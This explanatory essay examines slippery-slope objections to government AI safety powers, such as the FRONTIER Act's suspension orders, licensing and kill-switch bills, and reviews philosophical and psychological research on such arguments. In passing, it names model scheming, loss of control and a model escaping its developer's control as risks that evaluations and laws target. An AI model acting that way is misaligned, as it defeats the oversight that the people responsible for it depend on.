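# Slippery-Slope Arguments Against AI Safety Powers

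## What are AI safety powers, and what is a slippery-slope argument against them?

An AI safety power is legal or practical authority that a government holds to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. Such powers range from requiring companies to report accidents to ordering that a system be switched off. A slippery-slope argument against such a power is that adopting it will make a later, worse measure more likely, even though the power may be useful on its own. Most of the disputed proposals concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

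One example of a proposed AI safety power is in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90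 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

Suppose a company has publicly criticised a later administration, and that administration's Secretary issues a provisional order on the eve of the company's next launch, citing a risk of cyberattacks. The order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary can skip advance notice by stating in writing that the danger is too close. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary bears the burden of proof, but the Secretary's own department holds it. Ordinary court review begins only after a final order. If the provisional order lapses without one, the text seems to leave the courts nothing to review except a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a six-week delay might be enough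 to punish the company.

People with different politics have raised these fears. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, TechFreedom warned both conservatives and liberals to picture their political opponents "dictating what AI can and cannot say". The left-leaning Center for American Progress objected to any president having sole control over such a powerful sector, citing President Trump's record of retaliating against enemies.

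### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Six kinds of power recur in the proposals. Any ranking of them by strength is rough, since a harsh limit on distribution can hurt a company more than a lenient licensing requirement.

Compulsory reporting is the weakest of these powers. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, another House bill, would require certain developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model or the theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Officials could misuse such reports by leaking embarrassing ones about a company they dislike and withholding those about a company they favor.

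A testing power lets officials examine the model itself. A 2025 Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy run standardised and sometimes classified evaluations of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Testers would look for risks such as loss of control, "scheming behavior" and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* describes one plausible abuse, in which testers could search for answers that contradict the government's line on policy, or for diversity principles, and demand their removal before release.

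Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until the government agrees. The FRONTIER Act would not require this of AI developers. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, which amounts to registration, and the bill would license the outside organisations that assess the very largest developers. A licensing office can do harm without refusing anyone, by delaying a critic's application while approving a rival's. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections regardless.

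Limits on distribution govern who may receive a model. They most affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whereas a closed developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Export controls are one such limit. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department's 2026 export-control order against the AI company Anthropic raised questions about whether the company's feud with the Pentagon played a part. The power can be misused even without an order, if companies fear one. PYMNTS, relaying a Politico report, described industry representatives who were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case export controls followed.

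A blocking power lets a government stop the release of an AI model outright. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its Advanced AI Framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for it in an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposed remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer has corrected its violations. The standard example of how a government might abuse such a power is punishing a company just before a launch.

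Emergency shutdown powers apply to models already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Many people may depend on a model by the time it is shut down, and a government could cut off one that opposition campaigners or newspapers rely on in the week before an election. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers both blocking and shutdown, since an order can apply to development, release or continued use.

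### First step, feared outcome and added probability

A slippery-slope argument connects a first step, A, to a feared outcome, B. A is the proposed power, and B is the later power or use that the objector wants to avoid. In the example of the punished company, A is the power to issue emergency orders, and B is the use of that power against a critic.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) offers the definition that best suits this subject. It defines a slippery slope as any situation in which adopting A, a step you may like, has the effect of "materially increasing the probability" that other people will adopt B, a step you oppose. The definition is deliberately broad. A may lead to B by logic or by psychology, through courts or legislatures, in many small steps or one jump, and B need not be a bigger version of A. Volokh's running example is gun registration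 as A and gun confiscation as B. Someone deciding whether to support A must estimate how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead others to adopt B.

The third estimate is easy to get wrong, because B might happen anyway. The quantity that matters is the added probability:

added probability = (chance of B if A is granted) − (chance of B if A is withheld)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of politically motivated blocking within ten years is 12% with the FRONTIER Act and 9% without it. The bill then adds three percentage points of risk, and an objector who counts the whole 12% against it is including nine points that would exist anyway. How large a rise must be to count as "material" depends on how bad B would be.

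In the American case, the chance of B without A is well above zero because officials can use older laws. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a serious problem that the government was using potentially questionable authorities, written without anything like frontier AI in mind, and giving the affected company no due process. It urged Congress to legislate. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be a partial remedy, because it would be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause held, A might make B less likely.

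Volokh allowed for this possibility when he serialised the article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. One example in *Slippery Slope June* is that gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and so make confiscation harder to pass. The exclusivity clause, though, covers only actions that rest wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk, so an official who cited another ground could still use the older laws. It is uncertain whether this particular bill would make the later step more or less likely.

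### Who decides on B

A natural reply to any slippery-slope argument is that if B is bad, people can refuse it when the time comes. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the automaton objection, because anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as automata who cannot help doing the wrong thing.

Volokh answers that "we" are a society of people with different views, and those who adopt A may not be the people who later decide on B. One group can therefore have good reason to oppose A for fear of what another group will do with it. A can lead to B without anyone becoming irrational, since the later decision-makers may want B and choose it deliberately. A few changed votes can also be enough. If 46 members of a 100-member legislature would vote for B in any case, and five more support it because A exists, B passes, although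 the other 95 have not changed their minds.

The point applies with some force to AI, because officials whom nobody can yet name would hold so much of the authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would determine whether a risk is "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". A new Under Secretary for AI Security would run the rest of the system. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary that largely welcomes the bill, the Secretary would appoint this official with no Senate confirmation and no fixed term. The members of Congress who vote for the bill may have a clear line in mind between a dangerous model and an irritating one, but Volokh's question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw it in the same place.

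This answers the automaton objection, but it does not establish that any slope exists. A later government bent on B might achieve it just as easily without A, in which case A adds almost nothing to the probability of B, however bad that government's intentions are.

### Escalation and repurposing

The feared outcome can be escalation, in which a power grows stronger while serving its original purpose, or repurposing, in which officials use a power granted for one purpose to pursue another.

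The FRONTIER Act could escalate through a lower computing threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that Congress should allow changes in both directions, because better algorithms may produce the same dangerous capabilities with less computing. A lower threshold would bring more developers under the law for the same reason Congress passed it, so people could disagree about whether the change was regulatory creep or maintenance. Anthropic's framework also plans for this kind of change, suggesting that policymakers start with a lighter touch and revisit the choice as models improve.

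Officials can repurpose a power without expanding it. A tester who checks whether a model can help make a pathogen could use the same access, under the same statute, to demand that the model give friendlier answers about the president's tax policy.

Evidence that a power will grow stronger is not evidence that it will be used for new ends, or vice versa. If reporting rules in some industry led to licensing over twenty years, that is a reason to expect the same of AI reporting rules, but not to expect censorship, unless the stronger powers also ended up serving new ends. Likewise, a case in which officials turned a weak power against their critics is little evidence about whether weak powers become strong ones. Objectors often confuse the two, citing the growth of some agency as proof that politicians will abuse it.

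### Objecting to the power itself

Many opponents of AI safety powers object to the powers themselves rather than to what they might lead to, even when they use slippery-slope language. Adam Thierer's commentary for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects far-reaching political control of the technology as such. If a licensing rule would slow useful research or unconstitutionally restrain speech, the harm begins when the rule takes effect, so the objection doesn't depend on predicting what later governments will do.

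The two positions can be separated by asking whether the objector would accept A if B were impossible. Someone who would still refuse is objecting to A itself. Volokh notes that people who dislike both A and B sometimes argue only about the slope, because their listeners like A and fear B. This isn't dishonest, and those listeners still need to know whether the slope is real. But the two objections need different evidence, because the direct one depends on what A does, while the slippery-slope one also depends on a prediction about what other people will do later.

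### An early warning from advocates of regulation

Supporters of regulation have their own reason to take slippery-slope arguments seriously, because a measure that most people think beneficial can fail if enough of them fear what it will lead to. Volokh calls this a "slippery slope inefficiency". Firm limits on government power can then help regulation pass by making a modest first step safer to vote for.

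Some early advocates of regulating AI recognised that the powers they proposed could be abused. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was one of the first detailed cases for regulating frontier models. Its 24 contributors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to secure compliance, with licensing as one option. Its closing discussion of uncertainties listed "Enabling abuse of government powers" among the possible unintended consequences, along with lost innovation, concentration of power in a few companies and capture of the regulator by industry. It said the power to constrain AI development had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests", and also by corrupt or authoritarian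 regimes. It left open where the authority should sit, what checks it would need and how much power it would need at minimum to be effective.

Anderljung and colleagues included producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation among the capabilities that might justify regulation. A regulator responsible for preventing this would be judging political speech as part of its original purpose, so an outsider would struggle to tell when its powers were being repurposed. The 2026 proposals are narrower. Neither the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk nor Anthropic's list of covered risks (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research) mentions persuasion.

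The proposals differ more in their checks on these powers. Anthropic lists possible "safeguards against overreach". One would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except that in imminent cases it could take provisional measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing or inadequate independent evaluation, and not on its own assessment of risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act on the department's own judgement of the danger without first going to court, and a final order stands unless the developer persuades a court to suspend it or set it aside.

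## When is a slippery-slope argument a fallacy?

A fallacy is a pattern of reasoning that fails to support its conclusion even when its premises are true. Eric Lode noted in the California Law Review in 1999 that many introductory logic textbooks list the slippery slope as a fallacy. In *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo cite Lode's remark and reply that some slippery-slope arguments are valid and others are not.

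The question is hard partly because people call different arguments slippery slopes. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, reports that scholars still do not agree on a definition. Douglas Walton's *Slippery Slope Arguments* (1992) sorted them into four types, based on vague terms, precedent, chains of causes, and all three combined. Yet Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, complained that there was still no basic scheme for telling whether a given argument was a slippery slope. Judging AI safety powers requires separating only three forms, logical, conceptual and causal, because precedent works either as a demand for consistency or as a cause of later decisions.

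### The logical form

In the logical form, the reason for granting A also justifies B, so anyone who rejects B has to give up that reason for A. Jefferson's survey, *Slippery Slope Arguments*, takes an example from John Keown's 2002 book against euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that the same judgement would justify killing patients who cannot express a wish.

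This argument succeeds only if A and B do not differ in any way that matters. A supporter of voluntary euthanasia can answer that the patient's request is part of the justification, in which case it does not extend to patients who never made one. The argument can also run in the other direction. Some supporters of cognitive enhancement argue that because society already improves pupils' thinking through small classes, it should accept drugs that do the same.

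Suppose a minister defends a power to block AI models by saying that the state may suppress any information that could help a criminal. That reason is too broad, because it would also justify banning chemistry textbooks. The minister can still defend the power with a narrower reason, such as that the model would materially help someone kill more than 50 people. The objection doesn't depend on whether any government will ban textbooks, so LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, calls this kind of reasoning a consistency argument rather than a slippery slope.

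### The conceptual form

The conceptual form relies on a vague term that offers no stable stopping point. It follows the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and a million grains are. But if adding one grain can never turn a non-heap into a heap, a million grains are not a heap either. An objector to AI safety powers might similarly argue that no sharp line separates a model that designs a pathogen from one that explains how vaccines work, so a power over one is a power over the other.

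According to *Slippery Slope Arguments*, philosophers widely agree that this form is invalid. A blurred boundary shows only that someone must decide the middle cases somewhat arbitrarily. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but driving through a town at 90 is still unreasonable.

Vagueness becomes more dangerous when decision-makers follow precedent. Rizzo and Whitman show this in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* with a scale from zero to one, where one is the clearest case for taking some action and zero the clearest case against. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they lie less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.90 because it resembles the previous one. If they continue this way, the seventeenth step takes them to 0.10, a case in which they would have refused to act if they had met it first. Their mistake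 is to assume that if each case resembles its neighbour, the first must resemble the last.

The philosopher Bernard Williams borrowed a real example from Nelson Goodman. Experts accepted van Meegeren's increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a set of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. They saw how bad the forgeries were only after removing all of them from the set.

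A conceptual argument therefore needs evidence that officials or judges will compare each new case with the last one rather than with the original. Lode thought courts were more prone to this than legislatures because judges dislike arbitrary lines and want their decisions to be consistent. Whitman and Rizzo mostly agree, but point out that legislators sometimes avoid settling a disagreement by choosing vague wording, which agencies and judges must then interpret. The FRONTIER Act's loose definition of "imminent" leaves similar room for interpretation.

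### The causal form

In the causal form, A sets off events that end in B. One of Rizzo and Whitman's examples starts with a cap on the retail price of milk. Farmers earn less and so produce less, shoppers find less milk, and voters then demand price controls on what farmers buy, including cows. This can happen even if no one thinks that capping the price of milk is the same as capping the price of cows.

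Frederick Schauer's definition, from a 1985 Harvard Law Review article, fits this form best. The arguer concedes that the present case looks harmless and differs from the "danger case", but claims that allowing it will "lead to, or increase the likelihood of, the danger case". To support that claim, the arguer needs a mechanism for each step and some idea of how likely it is. According to *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the arguer needs to know how people will argue about the danger case when the time comes, and how allowing the present case will have changed which of those arguments persuade them.

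Naming a possible mechanism is easy, so it should add little weight to a slippery-slope argument. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, including a change in public attitudes and a loss of political power among gun owners, but considers only two of them fairly plausible. Those two are that a register would tell the police which houses to search and that it might give them legal grounds for the searches.

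### Multiplying the steps

A causal argument can sound more convincing than it is, because every step in it seems likely. Suppose A is a law that requires licences for frontier models on grounds of catastrophic risk, and B is a government refusing a licence because the company has criticised it. The objector predicts that Congress will add a vague ground for refusal, such as damage to public trust, that a later president will fill the licensing office with loyalists, and that the office will use the new ground against a critic. If each step has a 70% chance given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is:

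0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Three steps that are each 70% likely therefore lead to B only about 34% of the time, even though each step is more likely than not. With six such steps, the figure would be about 12%. But each 70% must be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. For example, loyalist appointments may pass easily in a Congress that has already added a vague ground for refusal. An objector who estimates each step in isolation will miss this and underestimate the chance of reaching B.

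The next step is to subtract the chance of B without A. Even without a licensing law, a hostile government might delay the critic's model by other means, such as export controls. If the chance of that is 20%, the law raises the probability of delay by about 14 percentage points.

That subtraction is correct only if the licensing law closes off the older route. If officials keep their old powers, they could still use them in the 66% of cases where the chain breaks. If they did so a fifth of the time, the total chance of B with licensing would be 0.343 + (0.657 × 0.2), or about 47%, and licensing would add 27 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether a new power replaces the old ones or adds to them. An exclusivity clause could roughly halve the added risk in this example.

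### Drawing a line between A and B

A reply similar to the automaton objection is that people can tell A from B and so can draw a line between them. Critics mock the idea of refusing a sound decision today "for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow". The reply defeats the logical form of the argument if the distinction is relevant, and it defeats the pure heap argument. It is much weaker against causal arguments, because people who make them usually agree that A and B differ, and the reply does not answer Volokh's question of whether later decision-makers will draw the line in the same place.

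Williams separated reasonable distinctions, for which someone can make a sensible case, from effective ones, which people can defend in practice. A distinction can be reasonable without being effective. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives, relying heavily on the rights of married couples. Three of the justices wrote that the ruling "in no way interferes" with state regulation of "sexual promiscuity", and at the hearing Justice White called abortion "a rather different problem". Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, traces how the Court relied on *Griswold* seven years later to protect unmarried couples' use of contraceptives, and the year after that used both rulings to support a right to abortion, with White dissenting. Many people welcomed these results, but the distinction based on marriage had not been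 effective in Williams's sense.

The sequence alone does not prove that *Griswold* caused the later rulings. Volokh allows that changing attitudes to sex might have produced all of them. He also gives an example of a predicted slide that never happened. In 1872 the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that it would otherwise have to accept incest and harems. American law later accepted interracial marriage without also accepting harems.

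An arbitrary line can restrain officials better than a principled one. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold has no deep justification, since a model just below it may be as dangerous as one just above. But an official cannot easily pretend that a small model is over the threshold, and could call almost any risk "imminent" if that were the test instead. Supporters of a power who reply that the law can draw a line should therefore be able to say who will enforce it and what would happen to an official who crossed it.

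### Enoch's argument against using slippery-slope arguments

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. He argues that such arguments work because people are imperfect at making distinctions and at acting on them. People will therefore also be imperfect at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. If they start by accepting good ones, they will end up accepting bad ones, so Enoch concludes that they ought not to use such arguments at all.

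Enoch's argument is itself a slippery-slope argument, but that isn't enough to dismiss it as self-defeating. Enoch can reply that anyone who trusts such arguments should be persuaded by this one, and that anyone who distrusts them already agrees with its conclusion.

Enoch's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that people are imperfect at using slippery-slope arguments to the claim that they are so unreliable that they should abstain. Someone who cannot stop after one drink may still know very well that one drink is dangerous, and may judge other people's risks accurately. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports experiments linking such arguments to how similar A and B are, which suggests that people respond to something relevant. A total ban on slippery-slope arguments makes sense only if the loss of good policies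 to bad arguments outweighs the harm that good arguments prevent. That is an empirical claim, and Enoch's reasoning about distinctions cannot establish it.

A ban would also require legislators to ignore a consequence of their vote merely because it came about through other people's choices. Volokh compares this to supporting a return to Prohibition while refusing to consider that a black market in alcohol might follow. To address unreliable judgement, Volokh suggests that voters can use simple rules and take advice from advocacy groups, which have more time to study policy. This only partly answers Enoch, because advocacy groups have reasons to exaggerate. Volokh admits that a slogan such as "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" may be less accurate than careful advice.

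LaFollette reaches a conclusion close to Enoch's for more practical reasons. He argues that an objector who has good evidence that A will lead to B should present it directly, and that without such evidence, the image of a slope merely plays on the audience's fears. A legislator can accept this advice and still consider the risk of later abuse when deciding on A. Enoch's worry is best taken as a reason to ask for more proof. Schauer, in a passage that The Incidental Economist quotes, thought many slippery-slope claims were "widely exaggerated" and should be treated sceptically, but he did not reject them all.

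### Slopes that run both ways

Volokh notes that refusing A may also have bad consequences, perhaps including B, if voters react against what they see as the obstinacy of A's opponents. Suppose Congress rejects a narrow power to test frontier models, and two years later a model helps someone carry out a deadly attack. A frightened Congress might then grant a much broader power in a week, with no hearings and no right of appeal.

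Precedent can also create a slippery slope towards inaction. On Rizzo and Whitman's scale, decision-makers can start with a case where doing nothing is clearly right and move up in small steps until they do nothing in a case that clearly calls for action. For example, a regulator that allowed one risky model might allow a slightly riskier one to be consistent.

Refusal also does harm if B turns out to be good. LaFollette cites a preacher who argued in 1846 against freeing enslaved people because a Black man might then become governor. The preacher was right that emancipation could lead to a Black governor, but wrong to think that would be a disaster.

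Some people try to avoid the comparison by describing a B so terrible that any risk of it seems unacceptable. In disputes over AI, one side can describe a permanent dictatorship that controls all AI, and the other an uncontrolled system that kills millions. LaFollette answers that a terrible outcome is no reason to avoid an action unless there is evidence connecting the two. The possibility of a nuclear meltdown is a reason for caution about nuclear power, but not about educating the poor. Societies also accept some first steps even though their worst outcomes have occurred. Volokh mentions that people keep police departments, which have led to police states in some places, because having no police would be worse.

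### When the charge is fair

A slippery-slope argument is a fallacy when it claims that A must lead to B but A only might. The weaker claim that A makes B more likely is not a fallacy in itself, but it is fair to call it one when the objector offers no mechanism, no estimate of likelihood, or no comparison with what would happen if A were refused.

Suppose an objector says that once the government licenses frontier models, it will end up licensing every blog. This argument fails on all three counts. The objector does not explain why an office that tests a few very expensive models would want to read blogs, why Congress would approve it, or why the courts would allow it. The objector also gives no estimate of how likely this outcome is, and ignores the risks of having no licences. The Incidental Economist gives a similar example. The federal government could in theory use its taxing power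 to tax incomes at 100%, but it has no incentive to wreck the economy, so there is no slippery slope.

A stronger objector would start with the office that a licensing law creates, which would have trained staff, access to unreleased models and the authority to make companies wait. A later administration that wanted friendlier models could use this office and add "political neutrality" to its licensing criteria. Companies losing money with every week of delay would have good reason to comply. The objector might estimate a 15% chance of this within ten years with licensing and 8% without, citing how often other licensing offices have acquired such criteria. The objector would also admit that going without licensing leaves some dangerous models unchecked and could lead to a harsher law after an accident.

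That objection isn't a fallacy, though it may still be wrong. Supporters of licensing could dispute the 15%. They could also lower it by writing a law that forbids any criterion based on a model's opinions and grants a licence automatically if the office misses a deadline. Or they could accept all seven points of added risk and argue that the protection is worth it.

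## How well do people judge slippery-slope arguments?

Some textbooks define slippery-slope arguments in a way that makes them all weak. An online textbook from the University of Arizona, for example, defines one as a claim that a policy will "unavoidably" lead to a series of bad outcomes, without clear evidence of how. This definition excludes the argument of the objector who estimated a 15% chance of misuse and gave reasons. Some psychologists have instead asked what makes one slippery-slope argument better than another, and whether ordinary people can tell.

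### Strength as a matter of degree

*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) proposed a Bayesian account of argument strength. It treats a person's belief as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), which new evidence should raise or lower. On this account, two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength, depending on their content. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) describes a fallacy as simply an argument that is weak in terms of probability.

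Slope arguments recommend a decision, so their strength also depends on how bad B would be. Decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose B would do 100 units of harm in the earlier example, where licensing raised its chance from 8% to 15%:

added expected harm = (0.15 − 0.08) × 100 = 7 units

Someone should support licensing if they think it would prevent 10 units of other harm, but not if they think it would prevent only 5. The objection gets stronger as B becomes more likely or worse, so a small chance of a catastrophe can be a better reason to refuse A than a large chance of a nuisance.

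Under this subjective standard, a verdict is rational if it follows from the person's own probabilities and values. Two people with different estimates can therefore disagree about licensing and both be rational. Someone who wildly overestimates the chance of B can also meet the standard.

A rival school, pragma-dialectics, holds that a fallacy breaks a rule of reasonable discussion, such as the duty to support a claim when someone challenges it. In the doctoral thesis *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) replies that some slippery-slope arguments are weaker than others even if we know nothing about who is speaking or why. For example, the claim that gay marriage will lead people to marry their pets is much weaker than the claim that voluntary identity cards will lead to compulsory ones. The rule about support can't explain the difference either, because applying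 it requires first judging whether the support is weak.

### Do people notice how likely and how bad B is?

In the 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues had 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four slope arguments, about voluntary euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and an end to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely B seemed and how bad it was. In the euthanasia scenario, the very bad outcome was "medical murder", and the milder one was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. In the version meant to make medical murder seem likely, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write. In the unlikely version, it promised strict guidelines and said that doctors who broke them would lose their registration.

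The students found the arguments more convincing when B was more likely and when it was worse. Corner's thesis reports three further experiments on slightly different topics, one of them with sixth-form students, and both effects appeared each time. In one experiment, arguments with likely outcomes received an average rating of 5.8 out of 10, and those with unlikely outcomes 4.4. The gap between arguments with very bad outcomes and those with moderately bad outcomes was about the same.

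It is less clear that people combined the two factors correctly, by multiplying them. If they did, likelihood should matter more when the outcome is worse. Raising the chance of B from 20% to 60% adds 40 units of expected harm if B would do 100 units of harm, but only 16 if it would do 40. Corner pooled the data from all 313 participants and found no significant pattern of this kind. The two factors did interact in one of the four experiments, but there likelihood made more difference to the milder outcomes, the opposite of what would happen if people multiplied.

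In a further experiment, eighty students rated their support for voluntary identity cards from 0 to 10, and later read one of two arguments against them. In the stronger argument, the cards would become compulsory, with a £1,000 fine, and the House of Lords favoured compulsion. In the weaker one, a milder rule would let people show their card at a police station within 28 days, and the Lords were opposed. Support fell by 1.25 points after the stronger argument and by 0.25 after the weaker one.

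Corner presents these results as evidence against Enoch's claim, in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, that people will fail to tell good slope arguments from bad ones. The results only partly rebut that claim, because the scenarios told participants whether B was likely. A voter who hears that AI licensing will lead to censorship usually isn't told how likely that is, and must estimate it or decide whose estimate to trust.

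### How one case can move a boundary

Corner and colleagues (2011) propose a reason why some slopes really are slippery. Most everyday categories have no exact boundary, so people decide whether something belongs by comparing it with members they already know. Once they accept a borderline case, they start comparing new cases with that one too, and more distant cases begin to look like members. For example, someone who learns that a 10 kg dog counts as underweight has more reason to say the same of a 10.5 kg dog than someone who knows only that a 5 kg dog is underweight and a 15 kg dog is overweight. The conceptual form of the argument can therefore describe what people actually do, even though it is logically invalid.

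The researchers had tested the idea in 2006 with an invented dispute over land in Finland. The government in the story protected places with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. It had refused places with 114 and 149 species and accepted places with 224 and 259. Sixty students then considered a place with 179 species. They also read about another place that was up for protection or had already qualified. Some were told it had 194 species, and others were told it had 218.

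Half of the students decided whether to protect the 179-species place. According to Corner, 11 out of 15 protected it when the other place had 194 species, but none out of 15 did when it had 218. The other half rated a housing association's argument that protecting the other place would lead to protecting the 179-species place too. They gave it an average of 4.0 out of 10 when the other place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. These students therefore found the argument stronger in the case where the first group was more willing to protect the 179-species place, although even then their average rating was below the midpoint.

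Corner also tested whether the same person would change their answer. Forty students classified the place with 179 species twice, first after learning that a place with 218 had qualified for protection, then after learning that one with 194 had. Most refused protection the first time, but half the group granted it the second time.

Another experiment used crimes instead of numbers. Fifty-two students read about an island that was dividing crimes into those with sentences of less than 20 years and those with sentences of 20 years or more. They rated a warning that if one kind of assault went into the lower group, assault with a gun would end up there too. The warning scored about 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife, and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. In the 2011 paper, Corner and colleagues also report that people's confidence in their classifications tended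 to be related to how they rated the slope argument, and that this relationship depended on how similar the argument's two ends were.

The Finnish students had only a vague phrase to guide them. If the law had required at least 200 species, the place with 179 would have failed no matter how the government had treated its neighbours. The mechanism applies only to slopes where people come to see B as acceptable. It does not explain the case of the punished company, where an official might have wanted to hurt a critic all along and only lacked the means.

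### What listeners infer about the speaker

People can also infer a speaker's views from a slippery-slope argument. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, gave 23 people 24 such arguments and asked what they could infer about each speaker's attitude to the initial proposal. In 77% of cases, participants wrote that the speaker opposed the proposal, and in 0.5% that the speaker supported it. Most of the remaining answers paraphrased the argument or were irrelevant.

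In a second study, 45 students rated the same arguments. The worse they thought B was, the more strongly they took the argument to imply that A should be rejected. On average, they gave B an 18% chance of happening, rising to 25% if A happened. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the arguments made B seem more likely. But no comparison group estimated these chances without reading the arguments, so the gap may reflect what the students already believed.

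The seven-point gap is also smaller than the added probability, because the 18% includes the possibility that A happens. If the students thought A had a 50% chance of happening, their ratings would imply an 11% chance of B without A, which makes the added probability 14 points.

The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 24 students as they read short stories. In one story, a character warned that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to involuntary euthanasia. Across all the stories, readers took about 2.2 seconds to get past the predicted outcome when the speaker was known to support the first step (here, legalising voluntary euthanasia), compared with 1.9 seconds when the speaker opposed it or had no stated view. A separate group of 45 students rated the arguments as less persuasive when they clashed with the speaker's known beliefs, but on average did not find the arguments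 persuasive in any condition.

This could be a problem for people who support a safety power but want better limits on it. If a legislator warns that licensing could lead to censorship, but means only that the bill needs an appeals process, listeners may think the legislator opposes licensing. The speakers in the stories had just one sentence to make their case, so a fuller explanation might prevent the misunderstanding.

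### Who finds these arguments convincing?

*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) found that more conservative people tended to rate slippery-slope arguments as more logical, across 15 studies with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Participants typically rated arguments about everyday matters, such as the claim that eating one cookie leads to eating ten the next day and eventually to regaining 15 pounds. On average, each standard deviation of conservatism went with ratings 0.24 standard deviations higher, so ideology accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. People at the political extremes did not reliably differ from moderates.

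The difference also appeared in about 57,000 Reddit comments, but it was very small. ChatGPT scored each comment for slippery-slope thinking from 0 to 2, and right-leaning communities averaged 0.47, compared with 0.40 for left-leaning ones. ChatGPT's scores matched those of human coders only about two-thirds of the time.

Two of the experiments give more direct evidence of how well people reason. In one, 500 participants read either a full chain, in which spending an extra $5 today leads to spending an extra $20 tomorrow and then to being broke, or a version without the middle step. They rated the full chains as more logical. But a full chain cannot be more probable than its final outcome alone, because that outcome could also happen in other ways. Participants may have reasonably preferred the fuller explanation, but the result suggests that an objector can make a forecast more convincing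 by adding steps, even though each one could fail.

In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Their average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. The drop was larger among conservatives than among liberals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

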